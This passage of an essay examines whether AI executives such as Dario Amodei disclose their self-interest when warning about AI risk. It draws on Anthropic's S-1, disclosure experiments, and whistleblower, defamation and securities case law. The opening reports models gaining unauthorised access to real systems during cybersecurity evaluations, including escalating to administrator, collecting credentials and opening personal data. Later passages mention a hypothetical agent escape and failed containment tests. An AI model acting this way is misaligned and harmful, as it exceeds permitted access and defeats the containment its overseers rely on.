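Investors were sometimes told more than other audiences. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed in the S-1 that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. When Amodei gave his reasons in September for slowing down, he described the OpenAI swarm's conduct at some length and added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, "including at Anthropic", with a link to the company's account. He acknowledged that his company was not an exception, but he centred his case on a competitor's failure. Anthropic may have disclosed the kind of detail that Lind kept from her committee because of securities law.

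The public and investors might have come away with different expectations of Anthropic on recursive self-improvement. In September Amodei wrote that it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz reads the company's S-1 as making it the core of the business plan, and he says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. Both statements could be sincere. Someone can believe that everyone should slow down and also that whoever slows down alone will lose, which is why Amodei asked for coordination. But a member of the public who read only Amodei's warning would not guess that the company's success depended on recursive self-improvement.

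Mowshowitz also concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will not pace itself unilaterally, except by admitting the embedded evaluators. Amodei had told the public the same thing, since the evaluators were the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone. But he put "We must slow the pace" in bold, and many readers probably remembered that better than the conditions. Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" in the September draft of its prospectus, according to Reuters. It also gave no figure in that draft for its safety research spending, though it had said publicly earlier that month that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

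In the letter at the front of Anthropic's S-1, the founders disclose a surveillance risk and the company's government work on separate pages, and readers have to connect the two themselves. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), the seven founders warn that authoritarian governments may use AI to build surveillance states. A page earlier, they say the company works with the US federal government and its allies in areas including "intelligence collection". Alex Randall, a former adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, objects that the founders don't explain the warning, and he thinks the danger isn't confined to dictatorships. Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic states that it forbids the use of its models for mass surveillance.

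Anthropic's lawyers do not appear to have softened the warnings in its draft IPO document during October. Byron Deeter, who invests in the company, told CNBC on 29 September that people were "just reacting to a draft", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. The public version kept the sentence about existential risk. It also lengthened the sentence on how AI could concentrate power and wealth, and added "erode trust" to the list of harms.

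### What an S-1 is for

Much of the difference between the essays and the S-1 arises because the S-1's *risk factors* section has to tell buyers what could make the shares a bad investment. Anthropic therefore describes harm to other people and then says how that harm could affect the company. For example, it warns that a safety incident anywhere in the industry could bring a public backlash and rules that "could adversely affect our business". That clause would be callous in an essay about the fate of humanity, but the law requires this kind of disclosure in an S-1.

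The warnings fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, but their length doesn't prove much. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that sprawling lists are common in such documents (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Mills counted 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, the owner of Facebook, but also 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that is not generally thought to threaten human survival. A long list can even hide a serious warning, because a sentence about extinction gets less attention among 93 pages on insurance, data centres and staff turnover than it would alone.

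Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects more to the purpose of Anthropic's IPO filing than to its wording. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) says that the filing covers how AI could hurt Anthropic's shareholders but not how its products could hurt everyone else. He notes that it mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow. He wants the company to also publish a "Public Risk Statement". His case is stronger because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires such companies to report on how they have served the people their conduct affects.

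Some of Chakravorti's examples are less persuasive. They include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. He doesn't trace these harms to Anthropic, so it is odd to expect its prospectus to cover them. He also runs the register of AI harms from which he takes the examples, so he has something to promote as well. But his main complaint is about an omission that the prospectus's legal form explains but does not remedy. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) says that the law makes the company warn people who buy the shares, and "nobody asked the rest of us".

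Amodei's essays fill some of that gap because he wrote them voluntarily for the public. Axios reported in January that his optimism depended on AI leaders and governments being candid with people. But he chooses what to cover in his essays, and no regulator checks them for omissions.

Anthropic's lawyers also have a reason to prefer dull wording. Chakravorti found that the company warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If a model causes a disaster, a vivid prediction of it by the chief executive could greatly help the other side in court. The muted language may therefore reflect caution about lawsuits rather than doubt about the danger or a wish to keep up the share price. That caution would still be self-interested, but it would push the company towards saying less.

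### Companies and audiences that are harder to compare

Nobody can yet make this comparison for OpenAI. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June, and Altman has since signalled that the sale won't go ahead amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, sold shares in June. Risk factors took up 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its prospectus. Musk has put the risk from AI as high as 20 percent, but Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors. If she is right, SpaceX's investors read nothing comparable, and the gap between what Musk tells the public and what his company tells its shareholders is wider than the one at Anthropic. SpaceX did warn investors about familiar harms,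 including nonconsensual sexual imagery from the "Spicy" mode of its chatbot Grok. Critics who complain that warnings about extinction crowd out present harms would find the reverse in this prospectus. Leaving out extinction might matter less in SpaceX's case, because AI is only one part of its business, which also includes rocket launches.

Executives and their lobbyists also talk to government officials in private. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, alleges in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that the company's co-founder Jack Clark talks publicly about alignment, but that in meetings with officials he differs little from OpenAI's lobbyists on extinction. If that were true, it would be a more serious failure of candor than anything in the S-1, because officials could act on the warning and would have no reason to suspect that they were getting a milder version. But the claim comes from one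 critic and is unverified. Officials who attended the meetings could confirm or refute it by releasing their notes.

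## Should executives disclose what they stand to gain?

Suppose Lind has now told the committee about the February escape and all forty containment tests, but hasn't mentioned that her company will sell shares in June, and nobody has asked. Candor requires her to volunteer whatever the legislators need to judge the danger. It isn't obvious that this includes the share sale, since AI agents will be just as dangerous whether or not the company sells shares.

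But the legislators do learn something about Lind from the sale. They can read the test reports, but when she says "one in ten" they have to trust that she weighed the evidence fairly, which the auditors and negotiators often failed to do. A patient would want to know that the doctor recommending a scan owns part of the clinic. She might still have the scan, but she would have a reason to ask another doctor first. Lind therefore has a stronger duty to mention her shares the more she asks the committee to take on trust.

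She owes them an account of her *interest*, meaning what she stands to gain or lose, and not of her motive. She can state her shareholding exactly, and anyone can check it. If Kant was right that nobody can be certain of her own motives, a confession that she had come partly for the money would be a guess. (In *Virginia Bankshares*, the US Supreme Court likewise held that an undisclosed motive isn't enough by itself to make a statement actionable.)

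### Doesn't everyone know already?

One objection to disclosure is that a chief executive's interest is too obvious to need announcing. For example, when Amodei published his January essay, SiliconANGLE (2026) remarked that he was optimistic about humanity's chances, "but he would say that", because he would benefit as his company grew.

But the reporter was discounting Amodei's *optimism*. Ng and Rolfes discount his alarm because they think it attracts investors. The Republican senator Bernie Moreno instead thought the warnings were at odds with Anthropic's coming share sale. In a letter to Amodei on 5 October, he wrote that he didn't understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning them that "your product could ultimately lead to their extinction" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Moreno knew about the sale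 and quoted a possible valuation of close to $2 trillion.

All of these people know that Amodei has an interest, but they disagree about which way it pushes him. They may also overlook parts of that interest. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's focus on safety had helped it win large corporate customers, because many of its measures against catastrophe also made its models more reliable and easier to control. For that reason the magazine called the January essay as much a "novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy. A reader who knew only that Amodei owned shares might not have guessed that a reputation for worrying about safety helps sell software to businesses.

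So the objection shows only that Lind needn't say she runs a company and would like it to make money. She should still mention the June date and the $20 million she expects to gain, since the legislators may not know about either.

### What happened when advisers came clean

A more serious objection is that disclosure can make things worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by having students estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and each received a suggested figure from an adviser who had seen the jar close up. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers wanted a high figure learned how those advisers were paid.

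Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their incentive stayed secret and about $24 when the estimators knew about it. The estimators who knew discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, which was too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Their final estimates were about $18, compared with $17 for those who hadn't been told and $14 for those whose advisers were paid for accuracy. With disclosure, the estimators earned less and the advisers who had misled them earned more.

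Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. They may also have felt it was fair to mislead people who had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and found support for each. Lind could be tempted in the same way. After telling the committee about her shares, she might say "one in five", expecting the legislators to discount it. If they lowered it only to one in seven, disclosing her shares would have left them further from her actual estimate than her silence did.

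Later experiments were less discouraging. The title of a 2013 paper by Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters summarizes its result: *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid one if they would have to disclose it. The coin-jar advisers could not avoid their conflict, but Lind could avoid hers by postponing her testimony until after the sale or promising not to sell any of her own shares for two years.

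Other work suggests that it matters who makes the disclosure. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that when advisers disclosed a conflict themselves, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, apparently because refusing would look like an accusation. They felt less pressure if somebody else told them, or if they could decide in private. In the 2011 experiments, people also discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice next to it.

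These results are hard to apply to a hearing. Legislators are used to rejecting witnesses' advice, and probably wouldn't worry about hurting Lind's feelings. But the estimators knew that their advisers wanted a high figure, while the committee may not know whether Lind's shares would gain more from alarm or from calm. If she discloses only that she owns shares, the legislators can't tell whether to revise her figure up or down. The experiments support better disclosure, and perhaps having the committee's staff print the witness's interests beside estimates from people with nothing to gain. They give little reason to keep those interests secret, because in ordinary life people can't correct for an interest they don't know about.

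### Confession as a sales technique

An executive might also admit her interest to seem trustworthy. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier's *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003) suggests this could work. In two experiments, they varied whether a company doing good works claimed to be acting only for the public or also acknowledged a benefit to itself. They also varied how obvious that benefit was. People judged the company worst when it plainly stood to gain but claimed to be acting only for others. Admitting the benefit largely prevented this damage. Forehand and Grier concluded that people object more to a company pretending to have no self-interest than to the self-interest itself.

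George Newman and Cain found a harsher reaction in *Tainted Altruism* (2014), which reports four experiments. In one, participants read about a man who volunteered where a woman worked because he hoped to win her affection. They judged him less moral if she worked at a homeless shelter than if she worked at a coffee shop, even though he helped the homeless only in the first case. Newman and Cain think people fault someone who does good for gain because they imagine him doing the same good without it, but don't think about how much good a merely selfish person could have done.

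If legislators react the same way, they may think worse of Lind, who warns them and profits, than of a competitor who sells the same agents and never mentions the danger. A columnist who thinks about the $20 million will imagine Lind giving the warning for nothing, but hardly anyone will imagine the competitor giving one at all. But Newman and Cain's participants were judging character, and a person can find Lind distasteful and still believe her.

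The two papers seem to conflict, since admitting a benefit helped Forehand and Grier's companies, while learning of one hurt Newman and Cain's volunteer. The difference may be whether people would have known about the benefit anyway. Admitting an obvious gain does a company little harm and keeps it from looking hypocritical, but revealing a hidden one gives people a new reason to think less of whoever benefits. If that is right, executives gain most from admitting interests everybody knows about and risk most by revealing ones nobody suspects, so a listener should give little credit for a rueful remark about being a chief executive and more for a fact that wasn't already public.

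### What executives have said about themselves

When AI executives talk about their own interests, how much they disclose varies considerably. Sometimes they only mention the accusation of self-interest, sometimes they admit an interest, and in a few cases they give a figure for it.

Amodei often mentions the accusation, as he did in his September essay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he denies that his warnings about jobs are an attempt to be a "prophet of doom". In August he replied on X to the investor Gavin Baker, who had blamed him for turning the public against AI and its data centres. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), he said that his messages had been about equally balanced between risks and benefits, and that the public distrusted companies in general and suspected them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought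 critics should complain that the companies hadn't yet delivered on their promises "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing".

An executive can acknowledge an accusation of self-interest without disclosing what he stands to gain. Doing so may even weaken the accusation, because listeners tend to assume that someone who raises a charge against himself has an answer to it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the council's president, Mike Froman, put to Amodei a cynic's view that the company's talk of its mission was "all marketing". Amodei gave examples of sacrifices Anthropic had made for its mission. It had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, and had funded research into the inner workings of AI models when that research had no commercial value. These examples are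 relevant to whether he means what he says, but they don't disclose what the company stands to gain, which was the cynic's concern.

Anthropic may also describe such sacrifices differently to investors. In thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An executive who tells the public about his sacrifices but assures shareholders they will be small is telling each audience only the part it wants to hear.

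In the January essay, Amodei ranked AI companies among the actors most likely to misuse powerful AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party and some other governments. He wrote that it was "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company" and that such companies should be "carefully watched". Fortune (2026) reported in February that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few companies had gathered, "almost by accident". In both remarks, he admits that people like him have too much power, which he could lose if his warnings succeed. He says less about what he would gain from giving them.

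Amodei comes closer to disclosing what he stands to gain in his autumn essays. In September, he wrote that Anthropic had tried to show that a company could "build carefully and succeed commercially", which makes safety part of its business strategy. He also argued that if companies slowed down together, they would have time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which means the leaders would keep their lead. In November, he admitted that his plan to improve the industry by example works better for a company in front, but that being in front also speeds everyone up. This is frank about a tension that critics had pointed out, although it also gives Anthropic a public-spirited reason to want to win.

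His figures are harder to interpret. He wrote in January that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that the company's valuation had risen more than sixfold during a year in which it publicly disagreed with government policy. People had told him to stop disagreeing publicly because it might bring unfavourable treatment, and he cited the rise as evidence that it hadn't hurt. A critic could use it to argue that speaking out pays. The figure doesn't show whether speaking out helped or hurt, because the valuations of AI companies were soaring whatever their chief executives said.

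In that essay Amodei also warned about inequality, imagining AI and related companies earning about $3 trillion a year and creating personal fortunes "well into the trillions". The size of his own stake became public later, in the company's S-1.

In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI. This was relevant, and more than most witnesses volunteer, but it was incomplete. He later said that he had held a small indirect stake through investment funds. The stake may have been too small to influence anyone, but listeners who hear "no equity" conclude that the speaker gains nothing if the company prospers. A chief executive without shares can still gain power, fame and business for his other investments.

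Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, disclosed an interest while arguing on the other side. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), he argued that releasing models openly would make the world safer, and explained that Meta could afford to do so because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. He also included a section on why openness was good for Meta, so readers could see that rules against open models would hurt his plans. In their brief replies to the September essay, Musk and Hassabis didn't mention what they stood to gain.

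### A disclosure worth having

A useful disclosure might start with the share figures in the S-1. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amodei held 240,637,980 shares before the offering, or 3.6 percent of the company's Class A stock, and was to sell 3,378,378 of them, about 1.4 percent of his holding. Almost all of his fortune would still depend on how the company did afterwards. A listener who knew only that he was selling shares might instead suspect him of trying to cash out at a high price.

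Share counts mean little to most people without a value. Before Anthropic had set a price, Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reported that the largest founder's stake could be worth nearly $24 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that the seven founders together might hold as much as $200 billion. These estimates are inconsistent, since seven stakes of $24 billion come to $168 billion, and an executive could spare his listeners the guesswork by giving his own. A 10 percent rise in the share price would add about $2.4 billion to a $24 billion stake. If the founder honored his pledge to give away 80 percent, he would keep about $480 million of that gain. The pledge is therefore worth disclosing too, but it doesn't remove the interest, because someone who plans to give billions to causes he loves also wants the price to rise.

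An executive's personal stake can be smaller than what the company stands to gain. Anthropic's offering raised more than $81 billion, so a 10 percent difference in the price would have been worth about $8 billion to the sellers, most of it presumably to the company. A chief executive who had given away every share would still want that money for chips and staff. Lind's disclosure should therefore cover what her company hopes to raise in June as well as her own $20 million.

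Neither figure shows whom the proposed law would hurt. This is the hardest part of a disclosure to get right, and the charge of regulatory capture depends on it. In his August post on X, Amodei said that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). He pointed out that many of the rules the company had supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, was unconvinced and argued that well-funded industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want.

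Some of this dispute depends on how much compliance costs. In a footnote to the January essay, Amodei says that SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose that complying with such a law cost every covered company $5 million a year. A company just above the line would pay 1 percent of its revenue, while Anthropic, which was on course for $65 billion a year in August, would pay less than 0.01 percent. A start-up below the line would pay nothing. At that cost, the law would be relatively harder on a mid-sized rival than on Anthropic, but it would be unlikely to ruin either. If compliance cost $100 million, the critics would have a much better case.

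Other proposals would affect rivals even if small companies were exempt. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes compulsory testing of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and says that authorities should be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous ones. Anthropic can switch off a model running on servers it controls, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A regulator might well block an open-weight release for that reason, giving companies like Anthropic the advantage that Ng suspects them of wanting. Blocking the release may be sensible if the model is dangerous, and in August Amodei said he wanted rules that leave room for open weights. But he could still mention the advantage when he proposes the rule. He could also say how much Anthropic is spending to promote it, since the passage in which he promises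 "substantial financial backing" doesn't include a sum.

Export controls raise the same issue. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to go "toe to toe" with the leading American developers, then called controls on chip exports "quite essential" for national security reasons. Wilcox counts such restrictions among the measures that could disadvantage Anthropic's competitors. Listeners could judge Amodei's advice better if they knew that the controls could both protect the United States and hold back a rival. Huang should likewise disclose his opposing interest, because Nvidia loses sales when governments restrict chips.

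Lind could disclose all of this in a few sentences. She might tell the committee that she owns $400 million of her company's shares and won't sell any this year, but that the company hopes to raise $2 billion in June. She could add that she expects the hearing to raise the value of her shares by about $20 million, though a bad enough scare might lower it. The tests she is asking for would cost her company and Castell's $3 million a year each, which Castell can afford less easily. If she still thinks the law should pass, she could use the rest of her twenty minutes to explain why.

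## How does the law treat true statements made from self-interest?

Courts and legislators have often dealt with people who told the truth, or what they believed was the truth, from a bad motive. The court cases concern employees seeking compensation for losing their jobs, a councillor whose opponent sued him for slander, and companies whose shareholders said they had been misled. These rulings don't govern what Lind tells a committee or what an AI executive writes in an essay, but the judges had to decide exactly what a bad motive changes, and they gave several different answers.

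### A grudge against the manager

Mrs Street worked as an administrator at the Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre from 1989 until January 2001. According to Thompsons' *Blowing the whistle*, she accused the manager, Mr Hampton, of committing fraud through a secret account and travelling abroad in working time. An investigation cleared him and put the allegations down to "mischief-making", as Personnel Today's *This week’s case round-up* reports. The centre dismissed her, and she claimed whistleblower protection under British law.

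The employment tribunal accepted that Mrs Street believed her allegations and wasn't after money. But it found that she had made them out of personal antagonism towards Mr Hampton, according to Brightmine's *Public interest disclosure*. The law at the time protected only disclosures made "in good faith". Mrs Street argued that her motive was irrelevant, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004). The statute separately required a reasonable belief that the information was true, so the judges thought that good faith had to mean more than honesty. They held that Parliament meant to protect people who speak in the public interest, and that a worker falls outside that purpose if her predominant motive is something else.

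Litigation Letter's *Whistle-blower's good faith* describes Mrs Street as lacking "sincerity of intention". This is close to the everyday sense of sincerity, in which a tailor's compliment is insincere because he wants the sale. By Searle's standard she was sincere, since she believed what she said. The judges didn't treat her grudge as evidence that she was lying, and they ruled only on whether she could claim protection from dismissal.

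They also accepted that whistleblowers often have mixed motives. Suppose one of Lind's engineers works in England and tells a newspaper about the February escape. He thinks the public ought to know, but he resents Lind for promoting somebody else. Under the 2004 ruling, he would have kept his protection unless resentment was his main motive. The tribunal would have had the same difficulty as Kant's readers in working out which motive was stronger.

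The rule also gave employers a reason to investigate the accuser instead of the accusation. People who work for a dishonest manager often come to dislike him, so their grudge may result from the wrongdoing they report. Dame Janet Smith, who led the public inquiry into Dr Harold Shipman's murders of his patients, recommended later in 2004 that Parliament remove the good-faith requirement.

Parliament changed the law in 2013. A worker must now reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, and bad faith no longer defeats the claim. According to the official notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, tribunals consider good faith only when deciding on a remedy, and may then cut compensation by up to 25 percent. If the engineer won £40,000 and the tribunal decided that he had acted out of spite, it could reduce his award to £30,000 but no lower.

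Under the new test, a worker must reasonably believe that his disclosure is in the public interest, but serving that interest needn't be his main motive. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in 2017 in *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed*. Mr Nurmohamed, an estate agent, had complained that his employer was misstating its accounts in a way that reduced managers' commission. He was most worried about his own pay, but about a hundred other managers stood to lose as well. The court held that he could still reasonably believe he was acting in the public interest.

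However, an English whistleblower who goes to a newspaper, rather than to his employer or a regulator, generally still has to show that he isn't acting for personal gain in order to be protected. If the engineer sold his story for £50,000, he would probably fail that test, even if his account of the escape was accurate. The law makes an exception for rewards provided by statute. American law relies on such rewards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. The engineer's wish to be rich wouldn't count against him there, as long as his information was good.

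### Two answers from Europe

Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. In 2003 he sent a newspaper two letters the office had received. In one, the deputy speaker of parliament asked the Prosecutor General to get personally involved in the case of four police officers under investigation for ill-treating detainees. The office dismissed Guja. The Moldovan government later argued that he had wanted to embarrass the people concerned rather than fight corruption.

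In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that the dismissal had violated his freedom of expression. It set out six considerations for such cases:

- whether the employee could have raised the matter in some other way
- the public interest in the information
- whether the information was authentic
- the harm to the employer
- the employee's good faith
- the severity of the punishment

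In assessing good faith, the judges called motive a "determinant factor". They said that a disclosure motivated by personal grievance or the hope of personal advantage, "including pecuniary gain", would not justify a particularly strong level of protection. They found no sign of either motive in Guja's case.

Eleven years later, the European Union took a different view of motive in *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which protects people who report breaches of EU law at work. Under Recital 32, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the directive's purpose, motives "should be irrelevant" in deciding who receives protection. People must instead have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. This requirement excludes anyone who knowingly gives false information but protects people who make honest mistakes.

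The directive is meant to supply the authorities with information that helps them detect and prosecute breaches. An accurate report does this just as well if the person who sends it hates his manager. Spite is a problem mainly when it leads someone to make things up, and the requirement of reasonable belief already deals with that. (The directive doesn't cover registered informants who report to enforcement authorities in return for a reward, because they come under separate procedures.)

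The European Court of Human Rights had a chance to adopt the same position in 2023. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in Luxembourg. After a television programme about the favourable tax deals the firm obtained for multinational companies, he gave the journalist sixteen more documents, mostly tax returns. The firm dismissed him, and the Luxembourg courts fined him €1,000. The courts accepted that he had acted in good faith, but thought the documents added too little to the public debate to outweigh the harm to his employer.

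In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held by twelve votes to five that Halet's conviction violated his freedom of expression. The court thought the tax returns he disclosed had added to the debate on corporate taxation, partly because ordinary taxpayers can understand a tax return. In its survey of European law, it quoted recital 32 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, which says motives should be irrelevant to whether whistleblowers receive protection, but it repeated that motive helps to determine whether a disclosure deserves protection. It agreed with the Luxembourg courts that Halet had not acted "for profit or in order to harm his employer".

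The court may have kept motive as a factor partly because employees owe their employers loyalty and discretion. Halet had also taken the documents unlawfully and broken professional secrecy, and four of the dissenting judges stressed that exempting someone from the criminal law is a powerful protection. It seems easier to excuse such conduct in a person who did it for the public than in one who did it for money. But the court has never treated motive alone as decisive. It considers all six points together, in no fixed order, and neither Guja nor Halet had a selfish motive for it to weigh. The two cases therefore don't settle whether the court would protect Lind's engineer if he sold an accurate and important story. Under the wording of the 2008 judgment, he would have weaker protection than Guja, but he might still have some.

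### A prejudiced councillor

The judges in Mrs Street's case also considered *Horrocks v Lowe*, a 1974 decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Horrocks was a Conservative councillor in Bolton whose company had an interest in some local land. Lowe, a Labour councillor, told a council meeting that Horrocks had misled his colleagues. He asked the council to remove Horrocks from a committee. Horrocks sued for slander.

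In England, truth is normally a complete defence to a defamation claim, however malicious the speaker, though Parliament made an exception in 1974 for people who maliciously publicise somebody's old criminal convictions. Motive matters when the statement is false or the speaker can't prove it true. The law still protects some of these speakers through *qualified privilege*, which covers occasions, such as council meetings, when a person has a duty or legitimate interest in saying something and the listeners have a matching interest in hearing it. A speaker who acts with malice, in the legal sense, loses the privilege.

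The trial judge found that Lowe believed everything he had said but had acted maliciously because he was so prejudiced against Horrocks. The House of Lords ruled in Lowe's favour. Lord Diplock, who gave the main judgment, noted that people rarely form their beliefs by searching carefully for evidence and weighing it fairly. If the privilege protected only those who did, it would protect hardly anyone. A speaker whose belief is honest can therefore keep the privilege even if the belief is careless or irrational, but one who doesn't care whether his words are true loses it, as a liar would. Frankfurt's bullshitter would lose the privilege, while someone like Lind, whose estimate may have drifted during forty speeches, could keep it.

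But Diplock said that a speaker who believes what he says still misuses the occasion, and loses the privilege, if his dominant motive is spite or some private advantage unrelated to the duty or interest behind the privilege. He added that courts should be very slow to find this of an honest speaker, because motives are usually mixed and a man may do his duty while enjoying the damage it does to an opponent. The speaker loses the privilege only if the wish to do his duty played no significant part in his decision to speak.

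Lind's warning about the whole industry defames nobody in particular, but a warning about Castell might defame him. Suppose she writes to a banking regulator that his agents have been emptying customers' accounts. She believes it but is wrong. If she wrote partly to protect the customers, she could probably rely on the privilege, even if she also hoped to win some of Castell's contracts. If she cared only about the contracts, Castell could sue her successfully, even though her mistake was honest. If the accusation had been true, he would have no claim, whatever her reasons for making it.

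### What directors believe, and why

Securities law is closer to the argument about AI executives, because it deals with people who describe their own business to an audience that depends on them for information. Sandberg owned shares in a Virginia bank. Another company, which controlled 85 percent of the bank, wanted to buy out the remaining shareholders for $42 a share. The bank's directors told those shareholders that they had approved the merger because it offered a "high" value for the stock. Sandberg said the directors didn't believe this and had recommended the deal because they thought it was the only way to keep their seats on the board. A jury concluded her shares had been worth $60.

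In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that directors' statements of their reasons or beliefs can mislead shareholders both about what the directors think and why they acted, and about the shares themselves. Shareholders have good reason to care about both, since directors usually know more than they do and have a duty to act in their interest. But the court held that an undisclosed motive or a lack of belief is not enough for liability. The plaintiff must also show that the statement was false or misleading about its subject, here the value of the stock. Sandberg could show this, but she lost because the merger didn't legally need the minority shareholders' votes.

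Justice David Souter, who wrote the opinion, gave a practical reason for the rule. If a hidden motive were enough for a lawsuit, anyone could sue over an accurate statement and use the case to search the directors' papers and question them about their motives. Companies might then settle weak claims just to end the search. Souter also thought directors would rarely lie about their reasons without also saying something misleading about the deal.

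Suppose Lind's company tells its shareholders, "We support the testing law because it will save lives," but her directors support it because it will ruin Castell. If the law will in fact save lives, the hidden motive alone wouldn't make them liable under this rule, though the statement would still be insincere. The court decided only that insincerity about motives shouldn't by itself be the basis of a lawsuit, so an executive who has stayed within the law may still have been dishonest about her reasons.

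The Supreme Court considered sincere opinions in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, sold shares to the public in 2005. In its registration statement, the same kind of document as Anthropic's S-1, the company said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug makers. Investors sued, but they did not claim that the company had doubted its statement about the contracts.

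Writing for the court, Justice Elena Kagan first concluded that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company that writes "we believe we are obeying the law" does state one fact, that it believes this, which is true if the belief is genuine.

The second part is less favorable to the company, because readers of such a document assume that an opinion in it has some proper basis. Kagan imagined one company that gave this opinion without consulting a lawyer, and another that gave it knowing that the federal government took the opposite view. Either company could be sincere and still mislead investors by leaving that fact out. A company doesn't have to mention every fact that points the other way, such as the doubts of a single junior lawyer when six senior ones have approved the contracts. Readers must also take account of any hedges and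 qualifications. The opinion is misleading if the omitted facts about what the company knew, or how it reached its opinion, conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

Lind might write in her company's registration statement, "We believe our controls are effective." She may honestly believe this, since the controls held in thirty-four of forty tests. Investors would still be surprised to learn that the controls failed the other six, and leaving that out could well be unlawful, even if she wasn't thinking about the share price when she wrote the sentence. She would probably be safe if she left out only one engineer's worry about a test that the controls had passed.

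The same reasoning applies to an estimate such as "one in ten", which listeners take for the result of a study. If Lind heard the figure at dinner, she could avoid misleading them by calling it a guess, as Amodei did in 2023. Kagan noted that people expect off-the-cuff judgments in daily life but not in a registration statement. An essay or a speech falls somewhere in between. American securities law can apply to an executive's statements outside formal filings if they mislead investors, but it has no general rule requiring speakers to explain the basis for a warning to the public.

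### Executives and whistleblowers

Whistleblowing law provides little evidence about whether AI executives' warnings are candid, because it determines who is legally protected. A critic might cite the 2004 ruling to show that a selfish motive taints a disclosure, and a defender might cite recital 32 in reply. But Mrs Street wanted compensation for her dismissal, and the judges asked whether she was the kind of person Parliament had meant to help. The directive likewise determines whom an employer may not punish. An official who receives a report from an angry employee can still question how far to trust it, even if the directive protects the employee.

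The same is true of the slander case, where Lowe wanted immunity from a lawsuit. Motive matters in all these cases because the speaker is asking for special protection that exists for a particular purpose. When shareholders sue over a registration statement, they claim that the company misled them, and courts look mainly at what the words led people to believe. An AI executive who issues a warning usually needs no special protection. Her listeners want to know whether they can rely on her, so their position is more like the shareholders'.

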